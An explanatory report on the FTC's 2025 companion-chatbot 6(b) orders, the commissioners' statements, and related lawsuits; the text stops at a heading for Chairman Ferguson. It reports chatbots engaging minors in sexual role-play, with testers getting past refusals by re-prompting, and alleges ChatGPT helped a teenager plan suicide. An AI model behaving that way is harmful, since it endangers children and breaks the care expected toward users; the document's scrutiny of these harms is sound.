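# FTC commissioners' statements on the 2025 companion-chatbot orders

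## What the FTC ordered and who explained it

On September 11, 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced orders requiring seven technology companies to report how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. A companion chatbot is a generative AI program that simulates human conversation and relationships with its user. All three sitting commissioners voted for the orders. Melissa Holyoak and Mark Meador each published a statement explaining the vote, and the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, gave his reasons in three sentences that the FTC quoted in its press release.

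Parents were already suing some of the companies. Ortutay (2025) described two of the cases in *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*. The mother of a Florida boy who killed himself had sued Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, over what she called his emotionally and sexually abusive relationship with a chatbot. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached their son in planning his suicide. Unlike these lawsuits, the FTC's orders are demands for information, and in issuing them the Commission accused nobody of breaking the law.

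### What the FTC can enforce

Congress created the FTC in 1914. Five commissioners lead it, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. The President appoints them, with Senate confirmation, to staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The FTC describes its two main missions as protecting competition and protecting consumers. The chatbot inquiry falls under consumer protection.

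The Commission's broadest consumer law is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) defines a practice as deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It defines a practice as unfair if the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

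Both tests can apply to chatbots, although neither mentions them. Advertising a chatbot as safe for 13-year-olds while knowing that it was not would be an obvious case of deception. Unfairness is harder to prove, and the companies hold much of the evidence. The Commission would need to know how badly the product had hurt young users, whether they or their parents could have prevented the harm, and how much the product benefited everyone else.

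The other relevant law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) requires the operator of an online service to notify parents and obtain verifiable parental consent before collecting, using or disclosing personal information from a child under 13. It applies to services directed at children and to any other service whose operator actually knows it is collecting such a child's data. COPPA doesn't cover children 13 or older, so it didn't apply to Adam Raine's conversations. It also governs what a company does with a child's data, which leaves the content of a chatbot's replies largely to Section 5.

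### How a 6(b) study differs from an investigation

When FTC staff suspect a particular company of unfair or deceptive practices, they usually use a civil investigative demand, which can compel documents, testimony and written answers. These investigations are generally non-public. If the Commission has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law, it can bring a case before an administrative law judge or in federal court.

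Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission require companies to file special reports, under oath, that answer specific questions about their business, conduct and practices. The Commission can use this power for wide-ranging studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose, so it can question a whole industry without first suspecting any one firm.

A company must answer a 6(b) order, though it may petition the Commission to narrow or cancel it. If the company fails to comply, the FTC can send a notice of default and sue. After a thirty-day grace period, the company owes a penalty for each further day it does not comply.

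A 6(b) study usually ends in a public report. The Commission may publish information that serves the public interest, but not trade secrets or confidential commercial data. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that collecting the answers, writing the report and getting it approved often takes years. The FTC set no public timetable for the chatbot study. In June 2026, nine months after the orders, Miller and Swift described the report as still forthcoming (*US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, 2026).

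A 6(b) study can lead to enforcement even though it has "no specific law enforcement purpose". Holyoak (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, wrote that 6(b) lets the Commission "approach its policy and enforcement work in an informed manner". Meador (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, wrote that targeted law-enforcement inquiries may follow the study if the facts warrant them, and that the Commission should act if those inquiries show a violation. The Commission may also share confidential answers with federal and state law-enforcement agencies that certify they will keep them confidential and use them only for official enforcement.

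In the *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies*, which authorised the inquiry, the commissioners relied on Section 20, the source of civil investigative demands, as well as Section 6. They directed the use of "any and all compulsory process" available to the Commission. The FTC announced only 6(b) orders, but this wording apparently allows it to send a civil investigative demand within the same inquiry. Lawyers drafting the companies' sworn answers therefore have reason to treat the inquiry as more than a research exercise.

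### The seven orders

The commissioners issued the resolution on September 10, 2025, and the cover letter to the companies bears the same date. In it Tabor (2025), the Commission's secretary, asked each company for a call with staff by September 25 to discuss the timing and format of its answers. The FTC published the list of recipients in its press release the next day:

- Alphabet, the parent of Google
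- Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI
- Instagram
- Meta Platforms, which owns Instagram
- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT
- Snap, whose chatbot is called My AI
- X.AI, Elon Musk's AI company

The seven orders cover six corporate groups because Instagram, which Meta owns, received its own. This is likely because the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, the template for all seven, tells a company not to seek information held by separately incorporated subsidiaries. An order to Meta alone might have missed records that only Instagram holds.

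The template contains 23 specifications, which are numbered questions or requests for documents, and one of them has eleven lettered parts. The subjects include revenue, ownership, safety testing, age checks, complaints and the handling of personal data. Each company had 45 days from the date it received the order to respond, and within the first 14 days it had to tell FTC staff which questions it could not fully answer from its own records. A company official had to swear to the finished report. Most of the questions cover the period from January 1, 2022, eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and several are not limited to any period.

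Two provisions will affect what the public learns. The FTC invited companies to propose narrower versions of the questions, so the published template may cover more than any of them finally had to supply. The Commission also promised to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so parents who read the final report may learn that some companies tested their chatbots poorly without learning which ones.

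OpenAI told Axios that it would engage "constructively" (*OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC*, 2025), and Character.AI and Snap said they looked forward to working with the FTC. Meta declined to comment, and Alphabet and X.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

### What counts as a companion

Everything in the orders depends on the term "AI Companion Product or Service", which the FTC defines as a program that uses generative AI and "can simulate human-like communication between the User and the program". As examples of how a program might do this, the definition lists offering "emotional support; social, educational, or professional advice or services; or entertainment".

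A role-play app such as Character.AI plainly qualifies because entertainment is one of the listed examples. The company tells users in every chat that a Character is not a real person and that they should treat what it says as fiction, but this disclaimer doesn't affect whether the app qualifies.

ChatGPT meets the definition, even though OpenAI offers it as a general assistant and much of its use has nothing to do with companionship. If a pupil asks it to explain photosynthesis and it replies in friendly, conversational prose, it is giving educational advice in a human-like exchange, which is enough. The test is what the program *can* do, so it applies even if the pupil isn't lonely and OpenAI didn't design the program as a friend. A company would also struggle to argue that its product is exempt because it offers a different service, since the listed services are only examples.

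The order's definition is wider than the FTC's own account of the problem. In both the resolution and the press release, the Commission described technology that simulates human-like communication *and interpersonal relationships*, but the definition leaves out relationships. Read literally, it would cover a homework tutor with no name or personality, if one of the seven companies offered one.

The broad definition makes sense because children use the same chatbots for homework, personal advice and emotional support, as Ortutay reported. A narrower one would have let a company leave out its most popular product by calling it an assistant. But the broad definition will also make some of the numbers hard to interpret, because the FTC asks for time spent by product and by age group, but not by purpose. The FTC couldn't tell an hour of algebra from an hour of confiding in ChatGPT unless a company's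 other records separated them.

The order's questions about characters are less sweeping. Several, such as a request for each age group's most popular characters, require an answer only "if applicable". Presumably Character.AI had to answer these, but a company offering a general assistant with no menu of personas could skip them.

### The reasons all three commissioners adopted

The resolution is the only document that gives the reasons of the Commission as a whole. It opens with the case for regulatory restraint. The commissioners wrote that AI is a young technology that could drive innovation, growth and productivity, so the FTC must "give AI the room to innovate and reach its full potential". They also listed some of its uses, including education and reducing product development costs.

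They then turned to the Commission's duty to protect consumers, an interest they said is "at its apex" where vulnerable people are concerned, naming children and the elderly. The order separates children under 13, teens from 13 to 17 and young adults from 18 to 24, but it puts everyone aged 25 or older in one group. The study's standard age breakdowns therefore cannot distinguish a user of 80 from one of 30.

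The commissioners cited as evidence media reports suggesting that some companies had released AI companions without adequately evaluating, monitoring and mitigating the risks to children's safety and privacy. The resolution gives two examples of unsafe output: instructions for violent, illegal or physically harmful acts, and indecent or obscene role-play with minors. It does not mention suicide by name, although suicide was central to the lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI.

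The privacy argument goes further than the press coverage in counting a companion's friendly manner as part of the privacy risk. Companies design AI companions to talk like a friend or trusted confidant, so a child may tell one things that he or she would not type into an ordinary website. The company may then sell that information or exploit it in ways the child did not expect.

The commissioners' statements would be weak proof of wrongdoing, because they described the harms with words like "suggest" and "may," named no company, and found no violation. They seem adequate grounds for a study, since the purpose of a study is to replace press reports with sworn answers. But the resolution cannot serve as evidence that the harms are common, which the commissioners did not claim to know.

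### Who voted, and in what form they explained it

The vote was 3-0, with only Republicans voting. President Trump had dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. Both sued. Bedoya formally resigned in June for personal and financial reasons, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court halts reinstatement of FTC commissioner*. Slaughter won in federal district court in July.

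Slaughter nearly took part in the chatbot decision. An appeals court ruling returned her to work in early September, but on September 8, two days before the date of the resolution, Chief Justice John Roberts let the President remove her again while the case continued, as Bloomberg Government's *US Chief Justice Lets Trump Oust FTC Commissioner for Now* (2025) reported. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, holding by six votes to three that Congress may not protect FTC commissioners from removal at will. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the ruling in detail. How Slaughter would have voted on the chatbot orders is unknown. In her absence, the FTC had no Democratic commissioner to dissent or to argue that a study was too little.

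Some of the three commissioners who voted explained their votes in more detail than others. Holyoak and Meador each issued a separate statement on September 11, a two-page document with footnotes on the commissioner's own letterhead. A separate statement gives only its author's views and is not binding, and a company answering the order has no duty to address the concerns in it.

Chairman Ferguson issued no separate statement. The FTC's press release lists statements only from Holyoak and Meador, and it quotes Ferguson without footnotes or an account of the evidence. The quotation pairs protecting children with American leadership in AI, much as the resolution does. Ferguson also voted for the resolution, so its reasoning is his as well, and it is much fuller than the quotation.

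## Melissa Holyoak: measure how children use the chatbots

Melissa Holyoak had been asking the FTC for months to study AI chatbots before it voted to do so. In her statement, she mostly argued for gathering facts and proposed no rule.

Holyoak began with economic growth, writing that AI could be a "momentous driver of innovation" and citing President Trump's January 2025 executive order on American dominance in AI. She then summarized the AI Action Plan, the White House's July 2025 plan for American leadership in AI, as calling for faster innovation and for dismantling unnecessary regulatory barriers. She wrote that the FTC would act consistently with that plan.

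Holyoak then turned to the Commission's duty to protect consumers, which she called especially important for children. She also acknowledged that chatbots "undoubtedly" have potential beneficial uses, including some not yet recognised, but she gave no examples.

Holyoak was also concerned by reports of alarming exchanges between chatbots and young users, and by reports that employees might have warned their companies about releasing the chatbots without enough protection for those users. Her footnote cites a Washington Post article about teenagers sexting with AI and a Wall Street Journal article about Meta.

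### What the Journal found at Meta

The second article, *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users*, appeared in The Wall Street Journal on April 26, 2025. After learning that Meta staff in several departments were worried, the newspaper's reporters held hundreds of test conversations with the company's chatbots. Meta AI, the main assistant, engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester began by stating an age and school grade. It often refused or changed the subject at first, but the reporters could regularly get around this by asking it to return to the earlier scene.

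Meta's employees had found the same weakness. One wrote in an internal note that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts" even if the user claimed to be 13. Another wrote that the mental health effects of bonding with chatbots were largely unknown and that Meta should not test them on young people. People familiar with the decision told the Journal that Meta, pushed by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. A spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

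Nusca (2025), in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report*, pointed out that Meta did not deny how its products had behaved. Meta called the Journal's scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", but it stopped accounts registered to minors from using Meta AI for sexual role-play. In later tests, the Journal found that the assistant still often allowed romantic scenarios with users who said they were underage.

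The tests proved that the chatbot could do this and that its safeguards were easy to bypass. They could not show how often real teenagers had such conversations, because the reporters were looking for failures. Meta's objection has some merit on that point, but the company was also best placed to supply the true figure.

### A year of asking for a study

Holyoak was interested in a study before the Journal's article. In her September 17, 2024 speech, *A Path Forward on Privacy, Advertising, and AI*, Holyoak (2024) warned against "salience bias", meaning the assumption that a few highly visible problems are signs of larger ones. She argued that the FTC should first learn more about AI through "a rigorous 6(b) study of market practices", targeted enforcement and outside research. She was talking about AI in general and did not mention companion chatbots.

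In the same speech she criticised her colleagues for calling personalised pricing, the subject of another 6(b) study, "surveillance pricing". She thought the name suggested the Commission had already made up its mind. In her 2025 statement she used more careful language, referring to "reports" of harm and "potential impacts" on children.

On April 22, 2025, four days before the Journal published its findings, Holyoak first proposed studying chatbots to protect children. The proposal was one sentence in her speech *Privacy Enforcement Priorities for the Digital Economy* (Holyoak, 2025). Earlier in the speech, she set a standard that applies equally to chatbots: the FTC must base its unfairness cases on sound economic theories of harm and reliable empirical research, and must weigh harms against benefits.

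Holyoak (2025) made her full case at an FTC workshop on June 4, in *Protecting Children and Teens in the Attention Economy*, where she called for a 6(b) study of companion chatbots specifically. She listed reports that chatbots had given young users instructions for crimes, influenced them to commit suicide or harm themselves or others, and role-played romantic or sexual relationships. She noted, without endorsing either position, that some child advocates had concluded minors shouldn't use companion chatbots at all and that some wanted Congress to legislate.

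Holyoak's September statement no longer uses the word "suicide". It refers only to "social relationships, mental health, and well-being", although Adam Raine's parents had by then sued OpenAI over his death. Holyoak did not explain the change. The FTC's order mentions suicide once, when it lists automatic referrals to suicide-prevention services among possible safeguards. Companies must still report what they know about suicide, because the order defines a "Negative Impact" as any actual or potential adverse effect related to the product.

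### The 62% rise in youth suicide

In June, Holyoak also cited a 62% rise in the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 from 2007 to 2021, after the rate had remained stable from 2001 to 2007. She urged her audience to pay attention to the correlation between such increases and teenagers' high screen use.

The number is accurate. It comes from *Suicide and Homicide Death Rates Among Youth and Young Adults Aged 10–24* (Curtin and Garnett, 2023), which used national death records and found a rise from 6.8 to 11.0 deaths per 100,000. But the data end in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbots covered by the orders cannot have caused the increase.

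It is also weak evidence about screens, because Curtin and Garnett described trends and did not test any cause. Among 10- to 14-year-olds, the rate tripled from 2007 to 2018 and then showed no significant change through 2021. It levelled off after 2017 among 15- to 19-year-olds but kept rising among those aged 20 to 24. An explanation based on screen use would have to account for these differences by age.

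Since then the rate has fallen. The Jed Foundation's *New CDC Data Show Youth Suicide Rates Are Declining*, an analysis by a suicide-prevention charity, found significantly lower rates in 2024 than in 2021 in all three age groups. Chatbots spread during those years, but crediting them with the fall would be just as mistaken, because national rates change for many reasons at once. A general decline could also hide a small harmful effect.

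Holyoak used the figure fairly modestly, as a reason to study how online technologies affect children's mental health, and it is adequate for that purpose.

### Matching her questions to the order

After the two concerns, Holyoak's statement is mostly a list of what the Commission wanted to know. Nearly every item matches a numbered question in the FTC's order. The order also covers employees' warnings, which she mentions among her reasons for the study but leaves out of her list.

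| Subject | Specification | What each company must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 8 | Minutes per user per day and month, for each age group |
| Popular characters | 7 | Each age group's 100 most popular characters, by users and by frequency and length of chats |
| Sexually themed exchanges | 10 | How common they are in each age group, and how the company decided what to allow |
| Testing and mitigation | 11–14 | Tests before and after release, harms found, safeguards considered and reasons for rejecting any |
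| Age limits | 16 | Age checks used or considered, and what happens when a user appears to be a child |
| Employees' concerns | 17 | All documents about concerns that staff raised, including the company's analysis |
| Parental controls | 20 | Research on the controls, their default settings and how many users opted in |
| Personal data | 22 | What the company collects, why, how long it keeps the data and who receives it |

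Some of these questions are better designed than Holyoak's summary suggests. The FTC asks companies for the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of time spent. Suppose half of a company's teenage users spend less than ten minutes a day with its chatbot, while one in twenty spends more than four hours. An average would combine the two groups, but the 95th percentile would reveal the heavy users, who are presumably the ones to worry about.

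Specification 10 addresses the dispute over Meta. It requires statistics on sexually themed replies to minors and the company's reasons for allowing or restricting them, so Meta would have to explain under oath any exemption for romantic role-play. The order does not define "sexually themed", so one company might count a kiss and another only explicit descriptions, which would make their rates impossible to compare.

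Holyoak said in June that few parents use parental controls and that many find them hard to locate or navigate. The orders' question on these controls would help with this problem, because a company must report how many users opted into each setting, by age group. If almost nobody opted into a setting, the company could hardly present it as its main protection for children.

Holyoak's description of the order is inaccurate in one respect. She wrote that the Commission sought to learn whether companies' collection, use, retention, sharing and sale of personal information "differs based on users' ages". Specification 22 instead requires companies to state whether data handling differs between registered users, unregistered users and paying subscribers, and whether parents can request deletion of a child's data. A company could therefore answer every part of it without disclosing that it treats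 a 14-year-old's data exactly like an adult's.

Other specifications cover some of the missing information. Companies must break down revenue by source and age group, which would show any income from selling children's data. They must also state whether their chatbots process users' messages differently by age, and how they profile users in each age group. FTC staff might piece together an answer from these responses, but they could still lack information on how long a company keeps a teenager's conversations compared with an adult's.

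### The case for counting first

The best argument for the study is the one Holyoak made in 2024 about salience bias. Lawsuits and newspaper investigations rightly concentrate on the worst cases, so we can't tell from them how common those cases are. The headlines might look much the same whether one teenage user in twenty or one in 100,000 had sexual exchanges with a chatbot, even though the two rates would call for different policies.

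Outsiders cannot easily find out how children use chatbots because the conversations are private. Surveys help a little. *Science & Tech Spotlight*, published in November 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, also examined how often young people sought such advice and how helpful they found it. But a teenager's opinion of the advice is poor evidence of whether it was safe. The companies have the conversations, and the FTC can compel the companies to answer questions about them.

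Guessing wrong could also do harm. In testimony to the House of Representatives in November 2025, Wei (2025) cited a study in which 3% of students reported that an AI companion had helped stop their suicidal thoughts. These self-reports don't prove that the chatbot saved anyone, but they are a reason to gather evidence before banning companion chatbots. Oddly, the FTC's order repeatedly requests information about negative impacts, but no specification requests evidence of benefits, which the agency would have to weigh in an unfairness case.

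### What the companies' figures cannot prove

The companies being studied supply the figures under oath and face penalties for false reports, so they are unlikely to invent data. The greater danger is that choices a company makes honestly could skew the figures. Each company decides what counts as a chat session, and its age breakdowns depend on how accurate its age checks are. If a 12-year-old signs up with an adult's birth date and the company doesn't notice, it will count that child's conversations as an adult's. A company that never looked for harm may also have little to report, although its answers on testing should show how hard it looked.

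Even perfect usage figures would not establish cause. If the FTC learned that the teenagers who spend the most time with chatbots are also the loneliest, the chatbots might be displacing their friends, lonely teenagers might be seeking out chatbots, or trouble at home might be driving both. The effect may also change over time. According to Wei's summary of the research, companions can reduce loneliness at first, but excessive or prolonged use can make it worse. A chatbot could therefore help a child in March and harm the same child in September, and usage totals for whole age groups would not show that change.

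A randomised trial could test whether limiting teenagers' use of companion chatbots affects their loneliness, sleep and time with friends. Researchers would recruit teenagers who already use a companion chatbot, with their parents' consent, and randomly assign half of them to a version with a daily time limit. They would measure the three outcomes in both groups at the start and again some months later. Because the groups would be assigned at random, a clear difference between them could be attributed to the limit. Testing a reduction in use also avoids the ethical problem of assigning children to something that might hurt them.

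Some companies may already have run relevant experiments. Technology firms routinely run A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users, and the FTC's definition of "Research" includes them. Specification 19 requires companies to produce any research, however old, on whether their chatbots are linked to negative impacts. If a company tested a feature and measured users' well-being as well as their time on the app, the result could be more useful than all the usage tables.

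Suicide is too rare for such a trial. At the 2021 rate, researchers would expect about one death a year among 10,000 young people, so they would need millions of participants to detect a moderate effect. They could more practically study a service that restricts a feature for minors, comparing users just under 18 with users just over 18. A jump in hospital admissions for self-harm at 18 would be evidence that the feature is harmful, unless something else that changes at that age explained it. Researchers would need to link individual accounts to health records, which the order does not ask companies to do.

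Evidence that a chatbot caused harm matters a great deal in an unfairness case but much less in a deception case. The Journal reported that Meta's guide for parents described its AI tools as "available to everyone" and did not mention romantic role-play, while employees were warning that the safeguards failed for 13-year-olds. Specification 9 covers what companies told parents, and Specification 17 covers what employees told the companies. If the two conflict, the Commission might have the start of a deception case without knowing whether any child became lonelier.

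## Mark Meador: a new kind of threat under existing law

Holyoak began her statement with economic growth, and Meador began his with a death. His first sentence reports that 16-year-old Adam Raine took his own life on April 11, 2025. In his last, he told the Commission it "should not hesitate to act" if it finds that companies broke the law. In between, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Chatbots have reportedly contributed to grave harm to minors.
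2. This danger differs in kind from the known risks of familiar internet platforms.
3. Nobody can yet say whether the models really behave this way, or why.
4. Chatbots are nonetheless products, and their makers must obey consumer protection law.
5. The FTC should therefore study them, and should act if later, targeted inquiries show violations.

Meador's argument for a study would hold even if the danger were not new, as long as enough children faced it and the companies held the evidence. But it depends on the reports being credible, and they vary a good deal in quality.

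### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Adam's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, sixteen days before the FTC announced its orders. Meador treated the death and the long record of conversations with ChatGPT as facts, but wrote that the chatbot had "allegedly" refined Adam's suicidal thoughts, told him he owed nobody his survival and helped with his plan.

A court should be able to check part of this easily by reading what ChatGPT wrote in the chat logs. But the parents' lawyers chose the passages that Meador quoted from their complaint. Even the full logs couldn't prove that Adam would have lived if the chatbot had replied differently.

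OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. Both sides could be right about the logs, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still give dangerous replies at other times.

The parents rely partly on strict product liability, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. They argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. On this theory they don't have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

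In January 2026 a judge grouped the case with about a dozen similar lawsuits, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), so one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have set a trial date or ruled on whether ChatGPT's output is protected speech.

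Meador also wrote that Adam's case "is not an outlier", because reports of chatbots amplifying suicidal thoughts have increased as chatbots have become more popular. His footnote cites two articles, one about the Florida boy whose mother sued Character.AI and one about an app called Nomi. These show that Adam's case isn't unique, but not that the risk to each user is rising, since more users would produce more reports even if chatbots were getting safer. Holyoak's warning about salience bias applies here, and Meador gave no per-user rate to address it.

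### What Meta's guidance allowed

Meador's evidence about Meta is stronger. Besides the Wall Street Journal's tests, he cited an August 2025 Reuters report on Meta's internal guidance for its chatbots. He quoted passages that allowed the chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to comment on how attractive a child was.

Meta confirmed to Reuters that the document was genuine but called such examples erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. It said it had removed the passages on romantic role-play with children after the reporters asked about them. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Meta pledged later that month to restrict its chatbots from talking with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and romance. Meta pointed to those changes when the newspaper asked about the FTC's orders.

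A company will find it much harder to dismiss its own written rules than a reporter's test, which it can call contrived, or a complaint, which it can call one-sided. The guidance shows what Meta was prepared to allow, but not how often its chatbots had such conversations with children.

Aura, a parental-monitoring app, found that 36.4% of 10,000 users aged 13 to 17 devoted their conversations with AI companions to sexual or romantic role-play, while 13.1% asked for homework help. These teenagers are probably not typical, because parents who install monitoring software may already be worried about their children. Aura also has a commercial interest in parents being worried.

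### The words Meador left out

Meador wrote that it was "imperative to ascertain whether and why" the models were behaving in these ways. In support, he quoted a passage from the AI Action Plan about how poorly developers understand their own systems. Holyoak had cited the same plan for its calls to speed up innovation. According to the plan, developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict. As Meador quoted it, the passage ends by saying that this makes it challenging to use advanced AI in "applications where lives are at stake", with an ellipsis before "applications".

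The longer quotation in Insurance Journal (2025) includes the missing words, "defense, national security, or other". They come from a section on making AI systems more robust and easier to interpret and control. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, notes that the section is motivated by national security and calls for a technology program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

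The cut makes the passage look more relevant than it is. The White House was chiefly concerned with national security, and it proposed research, but anyone reading only Meador's version could think the president's plan had already identified the danger to children. The shortened sentence isn't false, since "other applications where lives are at stake" can include a chatbot talking to a suicidal teenager. But Meador could have kept the five words and argued that the same ignorance matters when the user is 16.

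The passage also explains only some of his examples. If Meta's rules allowed romantic conversations with children, investigators can find at least part of the reason for them without examining the model's inner workings. The Raine case is harder to explain, because OpenAI presumably had no rule permitting ChatGPT to help a teenager plan his suicide. The FTC can compel companies to provide their policies, test results and staff warnings, but it can't obtain an explanation of a model's output that the company doesn't have. In its study, the FTC will therefore probably answer Meador's "why" better where a company made a bad decision than where its model did something unexpected.

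### Products or protected speech?

Meador wrote that chatbots are "products like any other" despite their "uncanny ability to simulate human cognition". Chatbot companies have argued otherwise in court, most prominently in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The plaintiff, Megan Garcia, is the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, the Florida boy in Meador's footnote. She sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders, and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders.

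The defendants argued that the app wasn't a product under product liability law, and that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. In its motion, excerpted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character Technologies compared the case with dismissed suits over music, films, television and video games.

In a ruling on May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, as the Supreme Court had once let a beer vendor assert the rights of its young male customers. But the company still had to show that a chatbot's output was speech, and Conway thought it had relied too heavily on analogy. The defendants had to explain *how* chatting with a Character is like talking to a character in a video game, because the Supreme Court had protected video games for communicating ideas through dialogue, plot and other devices. Conway was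 "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage".

She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app, not about the ideas or expression in it. A missing age check easily counts as a defect. A reply that encourages a suicidal boy is harder to classify, because the danger comes from what it expresses.

The ruling gives Meador limited support because Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and other judges don't have to follow her. Rinkerman's *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (2026) notes that she refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. The law firm Davis+Gilbert's note *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts her view with a Georgia state court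 ruling that suggested chatbot output could be expressive speech.

*Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, called her answer on speech unfortunate. FIRE, a free speech group, argued that she had broken with a long tradition of First Amendment protection. They have a point, because if a chatbot's words were never speech, a state could presumably forbid chatbots to criticize its governor without violating the First Amendment. But even if those words are speech, the companies' position doesn't follow, because courts already hold people liable for some speech, including fraud and defamation.

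The next significant ruling could come from another Florida case, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss it, arguing that the company could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A victim's widow replied in October 2026 that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

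Congress could settle whether chatbots are products itself. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Such a bill would be less necessary if courts already agreed that chatbots were products like any other.

The FTC could bring some kinds of cases without winning this argument. Section 5 applies whether a company sells goods or services. In a deception case, the Commission could challenge what a company told parents about safety, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. An unfairness case about the chatbot's replies would be much more vulnerable to a free speech defense, and Ferguson had already raised a First Amendment objection to an FTC complaint about Snap's chatbot.

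State attorneys general have relied heavily on deception claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly alleging that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The states object even to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app. These are still allegations, but a court could rule on many of them without deciding whether ChatGPT's replies are speech.

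### How new is the threat?

Meador called chatbots that endorse sexual exploitation and physical harm "a threat of a wholly new order". This is consistent with his calling them ordinary products, because the first description is about the danger and the second is about the law. Similarly, a new drug can pose a new kind of danger, and the law still forbids its maker from lying about it.

His reason for calling the threat new is less convincing. He wrote that familiar internet platforms present known risks and offer parental controls, but some chatbot companies had such features too. Character.AI told The Washington Times that it had invested heavily in age limits and parental notifications. Meador had also harshly criticized social media companies' controls three months earlier. In his June 4 speech, *The Attention Economy* (Meador, 2025), he told parents to take the companies' talk of family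 safety "with a very, very large grain of salt". He said the companies were trying to protect their ability to harvest children's data and make money from them.

The speech contains the basis for a better argument. Meador described Section 230, the 1996 law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post. If a predator messages a child on Instagram, a person wrote the message and Instagram connected the two. When a chatbot starts sexual role-play with a child, the company's own system produces the words, which makes it harder for the company to blame somebody else. Meador didn't make this argument in his September statement.

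### The comparison with tobacco

Meador opened the June speech by reciting familiar arguments: the country must support innovation, foreign competitors will overtake it, parents are responsible for their own children, and the research isn't settled. He then revealed that he was talking about Big Tobacco. He accepted that innovation and parents' rights matter, but said social media's defenders were using the same talking points to justify doing nothing.

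Two of those arguments reappear in the FTC's chatbot documents. The resolution Meador voted for says the Commission must give AI room to innovate, and Ferguson stresses American leadership in his quotation. Meador makes neither argument in his statement. His vote is still consistent with the speech, because he had objected to using these arguments as excuses for inaction, and the resolution authorized compulsory orders.

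His treatment of unsettled research is more awkward. In June he said it was "not all that hard to figure out" that anxiety and depression were connected to life online. In September he wrote that the answers about chatbots were "far from clear". The difference is defensible because companion chatbots are newer than social media, but he was too confident in June. He cited increases in major depression since 2010 of 145% among girls and 161% among boys, which have the same weakness as Holyoak's suicide statistic. Meador himself conceded that it is hard to isolate the effect of social media or smartphones, and the evidence for that effect is far weaker than the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer.

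The tobacco comparison works better when it concerns what companies knew. Meador quoted Meta's internal researchers, who had written that "[w]e make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls", and compared this with the tobacco industry's campaign to hide the harm from smoking. In its chatbot order, the FTC asks for this kind of material, including internal research and staff warnings. The comparison will be fair if a company's files show that it found serious harm and concealed it. A company that never looked for harm may still have treated children recklessly, but it won't have hidden known harm as the cigarette makers did.

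## Andrew Ferguson: understand the market before enforcing

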